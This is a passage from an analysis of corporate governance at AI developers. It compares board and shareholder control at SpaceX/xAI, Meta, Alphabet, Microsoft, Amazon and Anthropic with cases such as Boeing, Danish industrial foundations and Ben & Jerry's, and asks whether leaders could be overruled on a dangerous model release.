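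Under Zurn's test, a warning that an AI model endangers outsiders may not create a duty to act if the model breaks no law and doesn't threaten serious damage to the lab. The people it harms can't bring an oversight claim unless they own shares, and SpaceX limits even its shareholders' ability to sue.

### How correction failed at each company

Blue Bell's board had the legal power to order a recall, and Boeing's had the legal power to tell managers to stop delivering the 737 MAX. According to the shareholders, neither board had arranged to learn about the danger in time. Blue Bell's owners lost much of the money they had at stake, so a strong financial interest in safety was not enough to prevent the failure. These two companies were picked because people died, so they can't show whether family firms or widely held ones fail in this way more often.

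Boeing's directors knew about the new aircraft's first crash before the second happened. If the allegations were right, the problem by then was that they were unwilling to question the managers' account of it. It is unknown whether Blue Bell's directors would have acted if they had been informed. A court doubted that one of them would be willing to sue because of his relationships, which could also have made him slow to overrule the chief executive.

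Neither case shows whether a board could keep its decision from being overturned, the step where founder control matters most. Boeing had no controlling shareholder who could have replaced the directors for stopping deliveries.

A lab's directors may have less evidence of danger than Boeing's did, because the first serious accident with a model could also be the worst one. They would have to act on test results that experts interpret differently, before anyone has been hurt and when the chief executive can truthfully say that earlier warnings did not come true.

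## Companies controlled by foundations and trusts outside AI

The directors of Blue Bell and Boeing answered to shareholders, who lost money when safety failed. At some large companies in northern Europe, a nonprofit foundation holds most of the votes, and the foundation's board answers to almost nobody. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust are newer versions of this arrangement. The older companies offer some evidence on whether controlling foundations correct bad leaders, and on what happens when a foundation makes a mistake.

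### Denmark's industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body with a controlling stake in an ordinary company. The company's founder usually sets it up late in life, and under Danish law can't take the shares back. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that these foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The foundation's directors generally choose their own successors and receive fixed pay averaging about $13,000 a year. A government regulator can replace them for gross violations, but not for managing the company badly.

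Agency cost theories predict that foundation-owned companies will do poorly, since the people in control gain almost nothing when profits rise. Yet Danish studies have found them about as profitable as other companies, with steadier earnings. Hansmann and Thomsen caution that foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable of the other Danish companies, which then drop out of the comparison, while foundations can refuse to sell. They add that foundation-owned companies may lack the money for projects with modest returns, which raises their average return but not their total profit. Later research found that smaller foundation-owned companies did worse than comparable companies and larger ones did better. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* found somewhat weaker financial performance at these firms than at similar family firms.

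Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond age 40, compared with 10% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from selection. Founders typically create a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so companies that fail young are almost never foundation-owned.

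A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached age 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared, against 80% of the others. But founders presumably choose foundation ownership for companies they expect to last, and some of the companies that disappeared had merged with others, which a foundation can prevent. When Thomsen and his colleagues compared foundation-owned companies only with family-owned ones, they found no significant difference in how often companies closed or merged.

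Foundation-owned companies also took less financial risk. Equity rather than debt funded an average of 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. The gap was 11 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for size, industry and profits, or 6 points when they compared foundation-owned companies with family firms. Low debt makes bankruptcy less likely, and it may also help safety, since heavy debt seems to raise injury rates. Thomsen and his colleagues did not measure injuries or any other harm to the public.

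In an ordinary year, fewer executives left foundation-owned companies than left other companies with the same number of managers. After a loss, departures rose more at foundation-owned companies than at the others, especially compared with family firms. A foundation may find it easier to replace a hired manager than a family does to replace a relative. The stronger response did not appear among large companies, and the data do not distinguish dismissals from resignations. The finding is still some evidence that directors with no money at stake will act on bad results.

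Hansmann and Thomsen also scored 110 foundations, giving points for features that put distance between the foundation and its company, such as a separate board, a separate office or a second company to compare the first with. They gave further points for outside shareholders and a general charitable purpose. Companies whose foundations scored higher were more profitable. This may be because managers find it harder to win over distant directors, but a profitable company can also more easily afford a foundation with its own office and staff.

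### How Novo Nordisk's foundation changed the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors at Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Novo Holdings manages the foundation's wealth and describes its own purpose as earning returns that the foundation can give away as grants (Novo Holdings, 2025).

By the autumn of 2025, Novo Nordisk's share price had slumped and its chief executive had left. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Novo Nordisk’s Chair, Vice Chair, Stepping Down in Board Shake-Up* (2025) reports that the company also announced about 9,000 job cuts in September. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for re-election. They held seven of the twelve board seats. Sharecast News (2025) attributed their departure to disagreements with the Novo Nordisk Foundation over who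 should sit on the board in future. The five who stayed were the chief executive of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees.

*Novo Nordisk Announces Major Shake Ups to Board* (Hollan, 2025) notes that the foundation nominated the new candidates. Shareholders elected four of them on November 14. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was a former head of the company and already chaired the foundation. According to Novo Nordisk, he told the meeting that his tasks were to help management "regain its competitive leadership" and to prepare for his own successor.

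The foundation did not have to dismiss the old directors, who chose not to stand for re-election, presumably because they saw that they would lose a vote. The change took 24 days from the announcement to the election, and the five directors' independence did not protect their seats. A foundation can therefore be both able and willing to replace a board, and can make the change last.

But the foundation was responding to a commercial problem visible in the share price, and the company's profits pay for the foundation's grants. It has no such financial reason to replace a board that makes money by risking other people's safety. Sørensen's two posts also make the foundation less independent of the company, because as its chair he now has to judge a board that he leads.

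### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let nine of the eleven directors on Ben & Jerry's board choose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the finances and operations. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes this arrangement and how it broke down.

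For two decades Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Vermont. The board says that it objected and that Unilever then kept the factory open. The conflict became public in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The board objected to sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, while Unilever wanted them to continue. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that promise.

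At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, but it had also just published disappointing results, so it is unclear how much of the fall the boycott caused. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. The board sued, settled that December, and sued again in 2024.

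Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in late 2025. Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's independent directors, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

The board could object to the licence but could not enforce its decision. Unilever controlled the staff and transferred the rights without the board's consent. The first lawsuit was over whether Unilever was entitled to do this, and it ended in a settlement.

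### The case for letting investors remove guardians

Fried and Reiter describe mission guardians as "agents without principals". A goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to pay guardians by results, and investors at Ben & Jerry's couldn't dismiss them. Most critics, like Weiss, worry that such guardians will give in to outside pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and most of its members then lost their seats.

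They therefore favour a "kill switch", like the one at Anthropic, which lets a large enough majority of investors remove the guardians. The threat of removal should discourage guardians from acting unreasonably, and investors can end the arrangement if guardians still do so.

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They exclude Novo Nordisk because its foundation needs the company to make money. Three cases are too few to estimate how often guardians fail. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted twenty years before open conflict began. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in their paper.

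The harm to Ben & Jerry's mission is also less clear than the harm to Unilever. The ice cream was on sale in the territories before the dispute, so the board mainly failed to stop existing sales, although the licensee's rights did become permanent. The directors also won a promise of $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years, which they later accused Unilever of breaking. A power to remove the directors would have protected Unilever's shareholders but would not have advanced the mission as the directors understood it.

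### When a removable guardian gives way

A guardian that investors can remove may give in to them when the public most needs it to resist. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried says that if investors strongly object to a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off." He sees this as an advantage because it stops guardians from going too far. But guardians would face the same pressure over a necessary plan as over a reckless one.

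Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. This assumes that investors would recognise the danger in time and that avoiding it would be worth the cost to them.

Suppose a guardian wants to delay a model's release, which would cost the lab's investors $10 billion. Testers think an immediate release has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage that the delay would prevent, so the delay would avoid $20 billion of expected harm. But if the lab is worth $200 billion, its investors can lose no more than that, and their expected loss from the release is $4 billion. They would be $6 billion better off on average if they removed the guardian. Funds that own shares across the whole economy would lose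 more in a disaster, so they might side with the guardian.

A high threshold for removal would help. If removing a guardian takes 85% of the votes, any group with more than 15% can block it. The power could also go to someone other than investors. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation. A similar outside body, with no money at stake in a lab's next release, could replace the lab's guardians when their terms end. It could still choose badly, and it would need to know enough about AI to tell a cautious guardian from a foolish one.

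### How far the older cases apply to AI labs

AI labs' need for outside money is a major difference from these companies. Thomsen and his colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own cash flow. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors in a single round in February 2026. Raising this much gives even investors without a vote the leverage over guardians that Weiss describes.

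A lab may also have to make a safety decision before its board can be changed. Novo Nordisk's foundation took 24 days to change the company's board, which would be too long if a model were due for release in three weeks, so a lab's guardian also needs a veto over individual releases. The Ben & Jerry's board could object to a particular licence, but the contract had more than a year to run, so Unilever had time to find a way around the objection. A guardian that blocked a model for a month would gain that month for further testing, even if investors then removed the guardian.

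A delay would do less good if a rival released a similar model in the meantime. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take the profitable opportunities that a company with guardians gives up, so guardians at one or two labs may do little for the public. Fried also warns that extra approvals can slow down a fast-moving business, though slowing a dangerous release may be the purpose of having a guardian at an AI lab.

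The directors of Danish foundations are 64 years old on average, and many take the post at the end of their careers. They can judge a brewer from a distance because its profits are easy to measure and compare. There is no similar measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so people who oversee an AI lab from a distance may be less informed as well as more objective.

Denmark's foundation-owned banks may be a closer comparison for AI labs than its brewers, because a bank can look healthy for years while it makes bad loans. A 1988 law allowed savings banks to become listed companies controlled by foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen report that only six of the 17 that converted survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and foundation directors were partly blamed for monitoring them poorly. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that these directors felt less responsible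 because they had no successful founder's legacy to protect. The directors may also have failed to understand the risks, a problem that neither a charitable purpose nor a secure board seat would have solved.

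## AI developers with a controlling founder or no controller

Shareholders, not a trust or foundation, elect the directors of SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. At SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold most of the votes. Listed companies must disclose their main shareholders in a prospectus when they first sell shares to the public and in a proxy statement before each annual meeting. Developers without listed shares, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, publish no proxy statements, so outsiders know much less about who could overrule their leaders.

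### SpaceX and xAI

On February 2, 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, an AI developer he also controlled. SpaceX shares began trading on June 12 after an offering that raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). The draft prospectus, SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026), put Musk's share of the votes after the listing at 82.4%. Insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

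Musk holds about 46% of the stock by the prospectus's share counts, including 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote but has not yet earned. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he earns a billion of these only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The rest depend on market value and on data centres in space. Without the 1.3 billion shares, Musk would have about 40% of the stock and 78% of the votes.

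A 40% stake is large for a founder with this much control. It gives Musk a fairly strong financial reason to avoid decisions that damage SpaceX, but not to avoid decisions that harm only outsiders.

Once a 366-day ban on sales ends, Musk could sell every SpaceX share he owns outright, lose his overall majority of votes, and still choose most of the board. As long as any Class B share exists, Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. The Class B shares Musk sold would become ordinary one-vote shares, but the shares he hasn't earned would stay in Class B and let him choose those five directors, because everyone else together holds only about 480 million Class B shares. He could also pass Class B shares to relatives without losing the extra votes, so his family could eventually control SpaceX.

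Only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, so in practice no one can remove him without his consent. Bebchuk told Reuters that this is uncommon. Controlling founders usually let the board dismiss the chief executive and rely on their own power to replace the board.

SpaceX's directors could still vote to stop a particular model release. But Musk can remove any of them by written consent, without calling a meeting, and then fill the empty seats. He might do this on the same day they vote against him.

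The board counts five of its eight members as independent, but some of the five have other ties to Musk or to the AI industry. Steve Jurvetson was a Tesla director from 2009 to 2020. Donald Harrison is a senior executive at Google, a rival developer. Luke Nosek sat on the board of the AI lab DeepMind before Google bought it, so he may know more than most directors about how a lab works.

SpaceX planned to have two board committees after its listing, one to oversee the accounts and legal compliance and the other to handle pay and nominations. Neither has a stated duty to review AI safety. The full board oversees the company's main risks and can create other committees, so it could set up a safety committee without shareholder approval.

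### Who can sue SpaceX's directors

SpaceX uses a Texas law to restrict which shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. They must hold at least 3% of its stock, alone or as a group, to bring a suit like those against the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing. At the listing price, 3% was worth about $53 billion. Of the shareholders listed in the prospectus, only Musk and the investment funds of another director, Antonio Gracias, hold that much on their own.

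A group of shareholders that reached 3% would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. SpaceX shareholders would find it hard to win a claim about AI like the one against Blue Bell's board unless they could show that the directors had deliberately ignored the subject.

Shareholders must bring these and most other claims in the Texas Business Court, without a jury, and can't combine their cases unless SpaceX agrees. If a court refuses to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston, which would keep much of the evidence out of public view.

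Putting a proposal to a shareholder vote is also difficult. The proposer must hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds about 18% in total, so no other shareholder can meet the 67% requirement without asking him.

### Tesla with the same leader and one class of shares

Musk also runs Tesla, which has a single share class and no majority holder. Its board can dismiss him, and other shareholders can replace the board if enough of them agree. According to Mint, SpaceX's structure addresses some of his frustrations at Tesla, where he has faced shareholder lawsuits and campaigns for his dismissal.

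Musk is still Tesla's chief executive 16 years after the company went public. That alone doesn't show whether its directors have thought he was worth keeping or have been unwilling to act against him. Regulators have at times constrained him more visibly than the board has. In 2018 he posted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had secured the money. The US securities regulator sued, and he settled without admitting or denying the allegations, giving up the board chair for three years and paying a $20 million penalty.

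A Delaware court voided Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and he then moved the company's legal home to Texas. Delaware's supreme court restored the package in late 2025. A single share class therefore leaves more ways to challenge a powerful chief executive, but he may still be able to change the rules if other shareholders support him.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and is its chief executive and board chair. He holds 61% of the votes and roughly 13% of the stock, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a page from the international investor network PRI. He owns nearly all the shares that carry ten votes each.

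The stake he needs to keep control has fallen from 12.8% in 2016 to about 9.1%, because early investors and others sold many ten-vote shares, which then lost their extra votes. He could therefore sell nearly a third of his stock and still have a majority of the votes, though shareholders never voted to give him this freedom.

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) classes eleven of the twelve board nominees as independent. The board can legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, which SpaceX's board cannot do to Musk. But Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect a board that would reappoint him. Three of the independent directors, Patrick Collison, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu, run companies they co-founded and may sympathise with a founder who wants to keep control.

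In 2025 Meta reorganised its board committees. An audit and privacy committee now oversees accounting, privacy and whether products comply with regulations, and takes the lead on how the company uses data for AI. A risk and strategy committee covers the main business risks and opportunities. The lead independent director's letter to shareholders describes the board's work on AI as overseeing spending on staff and technology, the development of frontier models, and infrastructure, but doesn't mention whether models are safe to release. Either committee could take up that question, but Meta does not clearly assign it to one of them.

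### The warnings about children's safety

Meta's record on child safety gives some evidence of how a controlled board responds to warnings about harm. In its annual results, Meta (2026) told investors that regulatory and legal problems, including scrutiny of youth-related issues and trials due that year, could significantly affect its business. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), a shareholder proposal in May, called for the board's pay committee to study whether senior executives' pay should depend partly on improvements in child safety.

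In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Meta held a call with financial analysts on August 26, which its website lists as *Update on Agreement with Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

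The directors must have known about the problem, because they listed youth safety in their own letter among the subjects they oversaw. So if the board failed, it was either unwilling to insist on stronger protections or unable to make Zuckerberg accept them. Public filings do not record what directors told him in private, and he may have agreed to some changes they wanted.

The payment also doesn't prove that the board ignored good advice, since a company may settle to avoid the risk of a trial. Companies without a controlling founder resist shareholder campaigns too, and there is no otherwise identical company whose shares are widely held to compare Meta with. Still, the episode fits the prediction that shareholders' warnings have little effect when one person can outvote them all.

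The cost was modest for a company of Meta's size. The maximum payment is less than three months of Meta's 2025 operating profit, which was $83.28 billion. Zuckerberg's 13% share of the payment would be about $2.3 billion. Public officials imposed even this cost only after years of dispute, and a board considering a dangerous AI model might have only weeks to act.

### Alphabet and DeepMind

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, control its parent company, Alphabet, with 52.7% of the votes between them, while a professional manager serves as chief executive. Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, together account for 58.83% of the votes (Alphabet, 2026), and Class C shares carry none. Because so much of the stock is non-voting, the founders hold their majority with a combined stake of about 6%.

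Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, as nominees for re-election to the board, along with the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. John Hennessy, who is neither a founder nor an executive, chairs the board. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require directors to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so Page and Brin can decide every election if they vote together.

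Neither of Alphabet's founders has a majority of the votes alone. If they disagreed about a dangerous model, the other shareholders would hold the deciding votes, which can't happen at Meta or SpaceX. Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, is also easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk. The board can dismiss him, and if it refuses, the founders can together replace the board. The founders can therefore overrule him, and they have enough technical knowledge to question his decisions. They could also use this power to replace a cautious chief executive with one who would move faster.

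Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research. One option was a legal structure used by nonprofits. The founders argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in spring 2021.

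DeepMind's founders had sold their company, so they had no votes to force Google to accept an independent structure. They also relied on Google for money and computing power, and Weiss doubts how much a mission guardian can do when it depends on others in this way. Google's refusal was understandable, because it would have kept paying for research it no longer fully controlled. Independence might also have given DeepMind's leaders more freedom without making anyone better at correcting them. Alphabet's management can currently overrule the lab's decision to make a release or hold one back.

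### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and are major investors in other developers, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Each has one class of ordinary shares and no controller. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, chairs its board but holds far less than half the stock. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, is a professional manager. Satya Nadella, also a professional manager, runs Microsoft and chairs its board.

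A majority of directors at either company can dismiss the chief executive, and no single shareholder can reverse the decision. This makes the last of the four conditions for correction easier to meet than at Meta. Investors can replace directors who won't act, but thousands of them must agree, usually after a months-long campaign. A board with a good reason to stop a release would probably have time to do so before shareholders could intervene.

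Directors must also be willing to intervene, which is harder to ensure. Both companies earn large sums by selling computing power to AI developers, so a director who wants to delay a model may face opposition from other directors as well as the chief executive. Boeing also had no controlling shareholder, and its board still allegedly failed to question managers between two crashes.

According to Microsoft's 2024 Responsible AI Transparency Report, the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI policies and programmes. SpaceX and Meta assign this responsibility less clearly, but Microsoft's arrangement does not by itself require the committee to approve releases. In 2024, Amazon's board opposed a shareholder proposal for a separate committee on AI.

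Shareholders of these companies can also sue more easily than SpaceX's can. Neither Delaware law, which governs Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, nor Washington State law, which governs Microsoft, sets a minimum stake for an ordinary suit on the company's behalf. Oversight claims are still hard to win for other reasons.

### What founders and investors say about control

Page and Brin told investors in a letter before Google's 2004 listing that they wanted control so they could make long-term decisions without pressure to meet quarterly forecasts. They also said new shareholders would have little influence over strategy. Meta's board makes a similar argument against giving all shares equal votes, and adds that its directors provide strong independent oversight. In its prospectus, SpaceX defends its terms mainly as protection against hostile takeovers, because the terms would force a bidder to negotiate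 with the board.

The risk of a takeover doesn't justify making the board unable to dismiss Musk, because the same directors can reject a takeover and judge the chief executive.

Three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, the Council of Institutional Investors sent Musk and his board a letter of objection, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The council accepted that founders can create great value, but said that public investors would have little ability to hold the company's leaders accountable. It asked for one vote per share or, failing that, its usual seven-year sunset on unequal votes, and objected to the limits on lawsuits. Meta shareholders proposed a similar phase-out, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

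Where the same person is chair and chief executive, the council wants a lead independent director who must approve the board's agendas and the information it receives. This is one of the council's less prominent requests, but it may matter more for safety, because the director could give the board a tester's full report even if the founder preferred a summary. Musk could still remove the director, but he would have to do so openly.

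*The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), by the investor advocacy group Open MIC, argues that AI is too consequential for a few "founder kings" to govern. It blames harm caused by social media companies on their founders' protection from investors. Meta's settlement is consistent with that claim, but the group assumes that investors with more votes would have used them for safety. Some investors did campaign on child safety, but others may have cared mainly about advertising revenue.

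Investors can also accept a founder's control if they expect to make money. Investors who bought SpaceX shares knew its terms, and the shares rose 19% on the first day of trading.

The table compares the five companies under the terms in force in 2026, except where it gives another year.

| Company | Controller's votes and stake | Who can remove the chief executive | Minimum stake to sue on the company's behalf | Board body for AI safety |
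|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk: about 82% of votes; about 40% of stock, or 46% with unearned shares | Class B holders, in practice Musk | 3% | No specific committee; full board oversees main risks |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: 61% of votes; about 13% of stock | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | None | No clear assignment; two committees cover related risks |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin: 52.7% of votes; about 6% of stock is enough to carry them | The board, which the two founders can replace together | None | Full board has general oversight |
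| Microsoft | No controller | The board | None | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee (2024) |
| Amazon | No controller | The board | None | No separate AI committee (2024) |

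## Anthropic's trust, founder company and board

Anthropic's founders choose three of its seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Musk and Zuckerberg, by contrast, can each choose a majority of their company's directors. But Anthropic's founders gained new voting power when the company listed its shares in November 2026, and on one reading of the rules they can now overrule the trust if employees support them.

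### How the trust came to choose most of the board

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started the company in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it thought this legal form wasn't enough, because it doesn't make directors answer to the public if they put profit first.

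Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The stock also gave the trustees the right to advance notice of some board actions that could materially affect the company. The trustees manage the trust for a purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

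Early critics doubted that the trust could do anything investors disliked. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the trust's terms and said that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. The blog's later post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives some support for this, quoting a clause in the company's charter that provides two ways to change the trust's rights. Holders of 85% of the votes, excluding the trust's own stock and non-voting shares, could do it. So could the founders, holders of half the earliest preferred shares, and holders of three quarters of the votes attached to the other preferred shares, if all three groups acted together.

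The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, a right it has held since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Zinner wrote the newsletter article with a bot, and it cites the final prospectus.

Until 2026 Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to give its founders extra votes to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. In September Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the plan, which CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* compares to founder control at the software company Palantir. Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19.

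### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the common stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
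| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including electing the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Founder LLC can win any such vote that needs only a simple majority. If Anthropic issues more shares, the new holders share the same 49.9% of the vote with the existing shareholders other than Founder LLC.

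Zinner reports that after the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N. If either company sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares generally become Class A and gain votes, which would reduce other investors' influence but not the founders'.

Amazon and Google could still put pressure on Anthropic, because both also supply it with computing power. Seven technology companies, most of them suppliers, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares at the time of the listing. Their contracts set conditions on when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that a supplier with these rights hasn't necessarily used them to influence Anthropic.

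Weiss's argument that a start-up's backers can force a guardian to give in is weaker for a company with plenty of cash. Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from the share sales, and about $71 billion of its commitments were due in the year after September 30. But its commitments totaled roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Even trustees with no financial stake would have to consider whether a long delay would leave the company unable to pay.

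### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them therefore control the general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

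This arrangement divides power among more people than Meta's or SpaceX's does. If Dario Amodei wanted to sell the company and four of the other founders disagreed, they could vote the share against him. This protection works only if they are willing to oppose him, and the seven founders have worked together closely for years.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share follows the public's vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. For example, if six founders remain and split three against three, and Class A holders vote 70% to 30% for a proposal, the Class F votes would also split 70% to 30%, so public investors would decide the result.

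A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and the other members can remove a founder for "cause". The special share ends if there are fewer than three members for 90 days. According to The Straits Times, founders' successors count towards the three, so the share might outlast some of the founders.

Control could become more concentrated before it ends. If only three members were left, the Amodei siblings could make up a majority.

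The founders' financial stake is small for people with this much voting power. Financial Express reports that each founder has between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, including some options and shares they had yet to receive, for a total of 1.7 billion. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, so it must have about 17 billion shares in all. The seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company, or about 1.4% each.

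Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of these shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. If all seven founders did so, they would hold a majority of the general vote with about 0.2% of the stock, whereas Zuckerberg needs about 9.1% of Meta's stock for a majority there.

Each founder has pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. If delaying a release cost the company $10 billion, a founder's 1.4% stake would lose about $140 million, of which only about $28 million would come from the shares they plan to keep. A founder who wanted to be cautious could easily afford that loss. But a founder who valued being first at $100 million, and counted only the shares they plan to keep, would favour a release that cost the company up to about $36 billion.

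### The directors and the trustees

At the time of the listing, the general vote was to elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third director. The founders can keep all three in place without any other shareholder's support. They can't use the Class F share to elect or remove the trust's four directors.

One of those four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner. This could matter in a close dispute because the trust has a majority of only one. If that seat became empty and no replacement was approved, the board could split three to three.

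The board has a safety and risk committee, unlike the boards of SpaceX, Meta and Amazon. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan works in an industry that must test products for safety before selling them. Neither he nor Liddell made his career in AI, so they will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret test results. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the board's lead independent director.

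Most of the directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees. The nominating and governance committee is not fully independent because Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, allows this because the trust's right to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. The trust's power is supposed to make directors more independent of management, but it also allows a senior manager to help choose nominees.

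The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote. They notify the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, in advance, so it can comment on a candidate before they vote. A founder therefore can't choose a trustee's replacement when the term ends.

The trust has five seats and had four trustees at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic had welcomed for his background in law and international affairs, was no longer a trustee.

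When the Class F share ends, the board will become staggered, with about a third of the directors up for election each year. This will slow down hostile buyers, but also investors who want to replace bad directors. The trust's stock has no end date. If someone who did not share Anthropic's mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

### Who can overrule the trust

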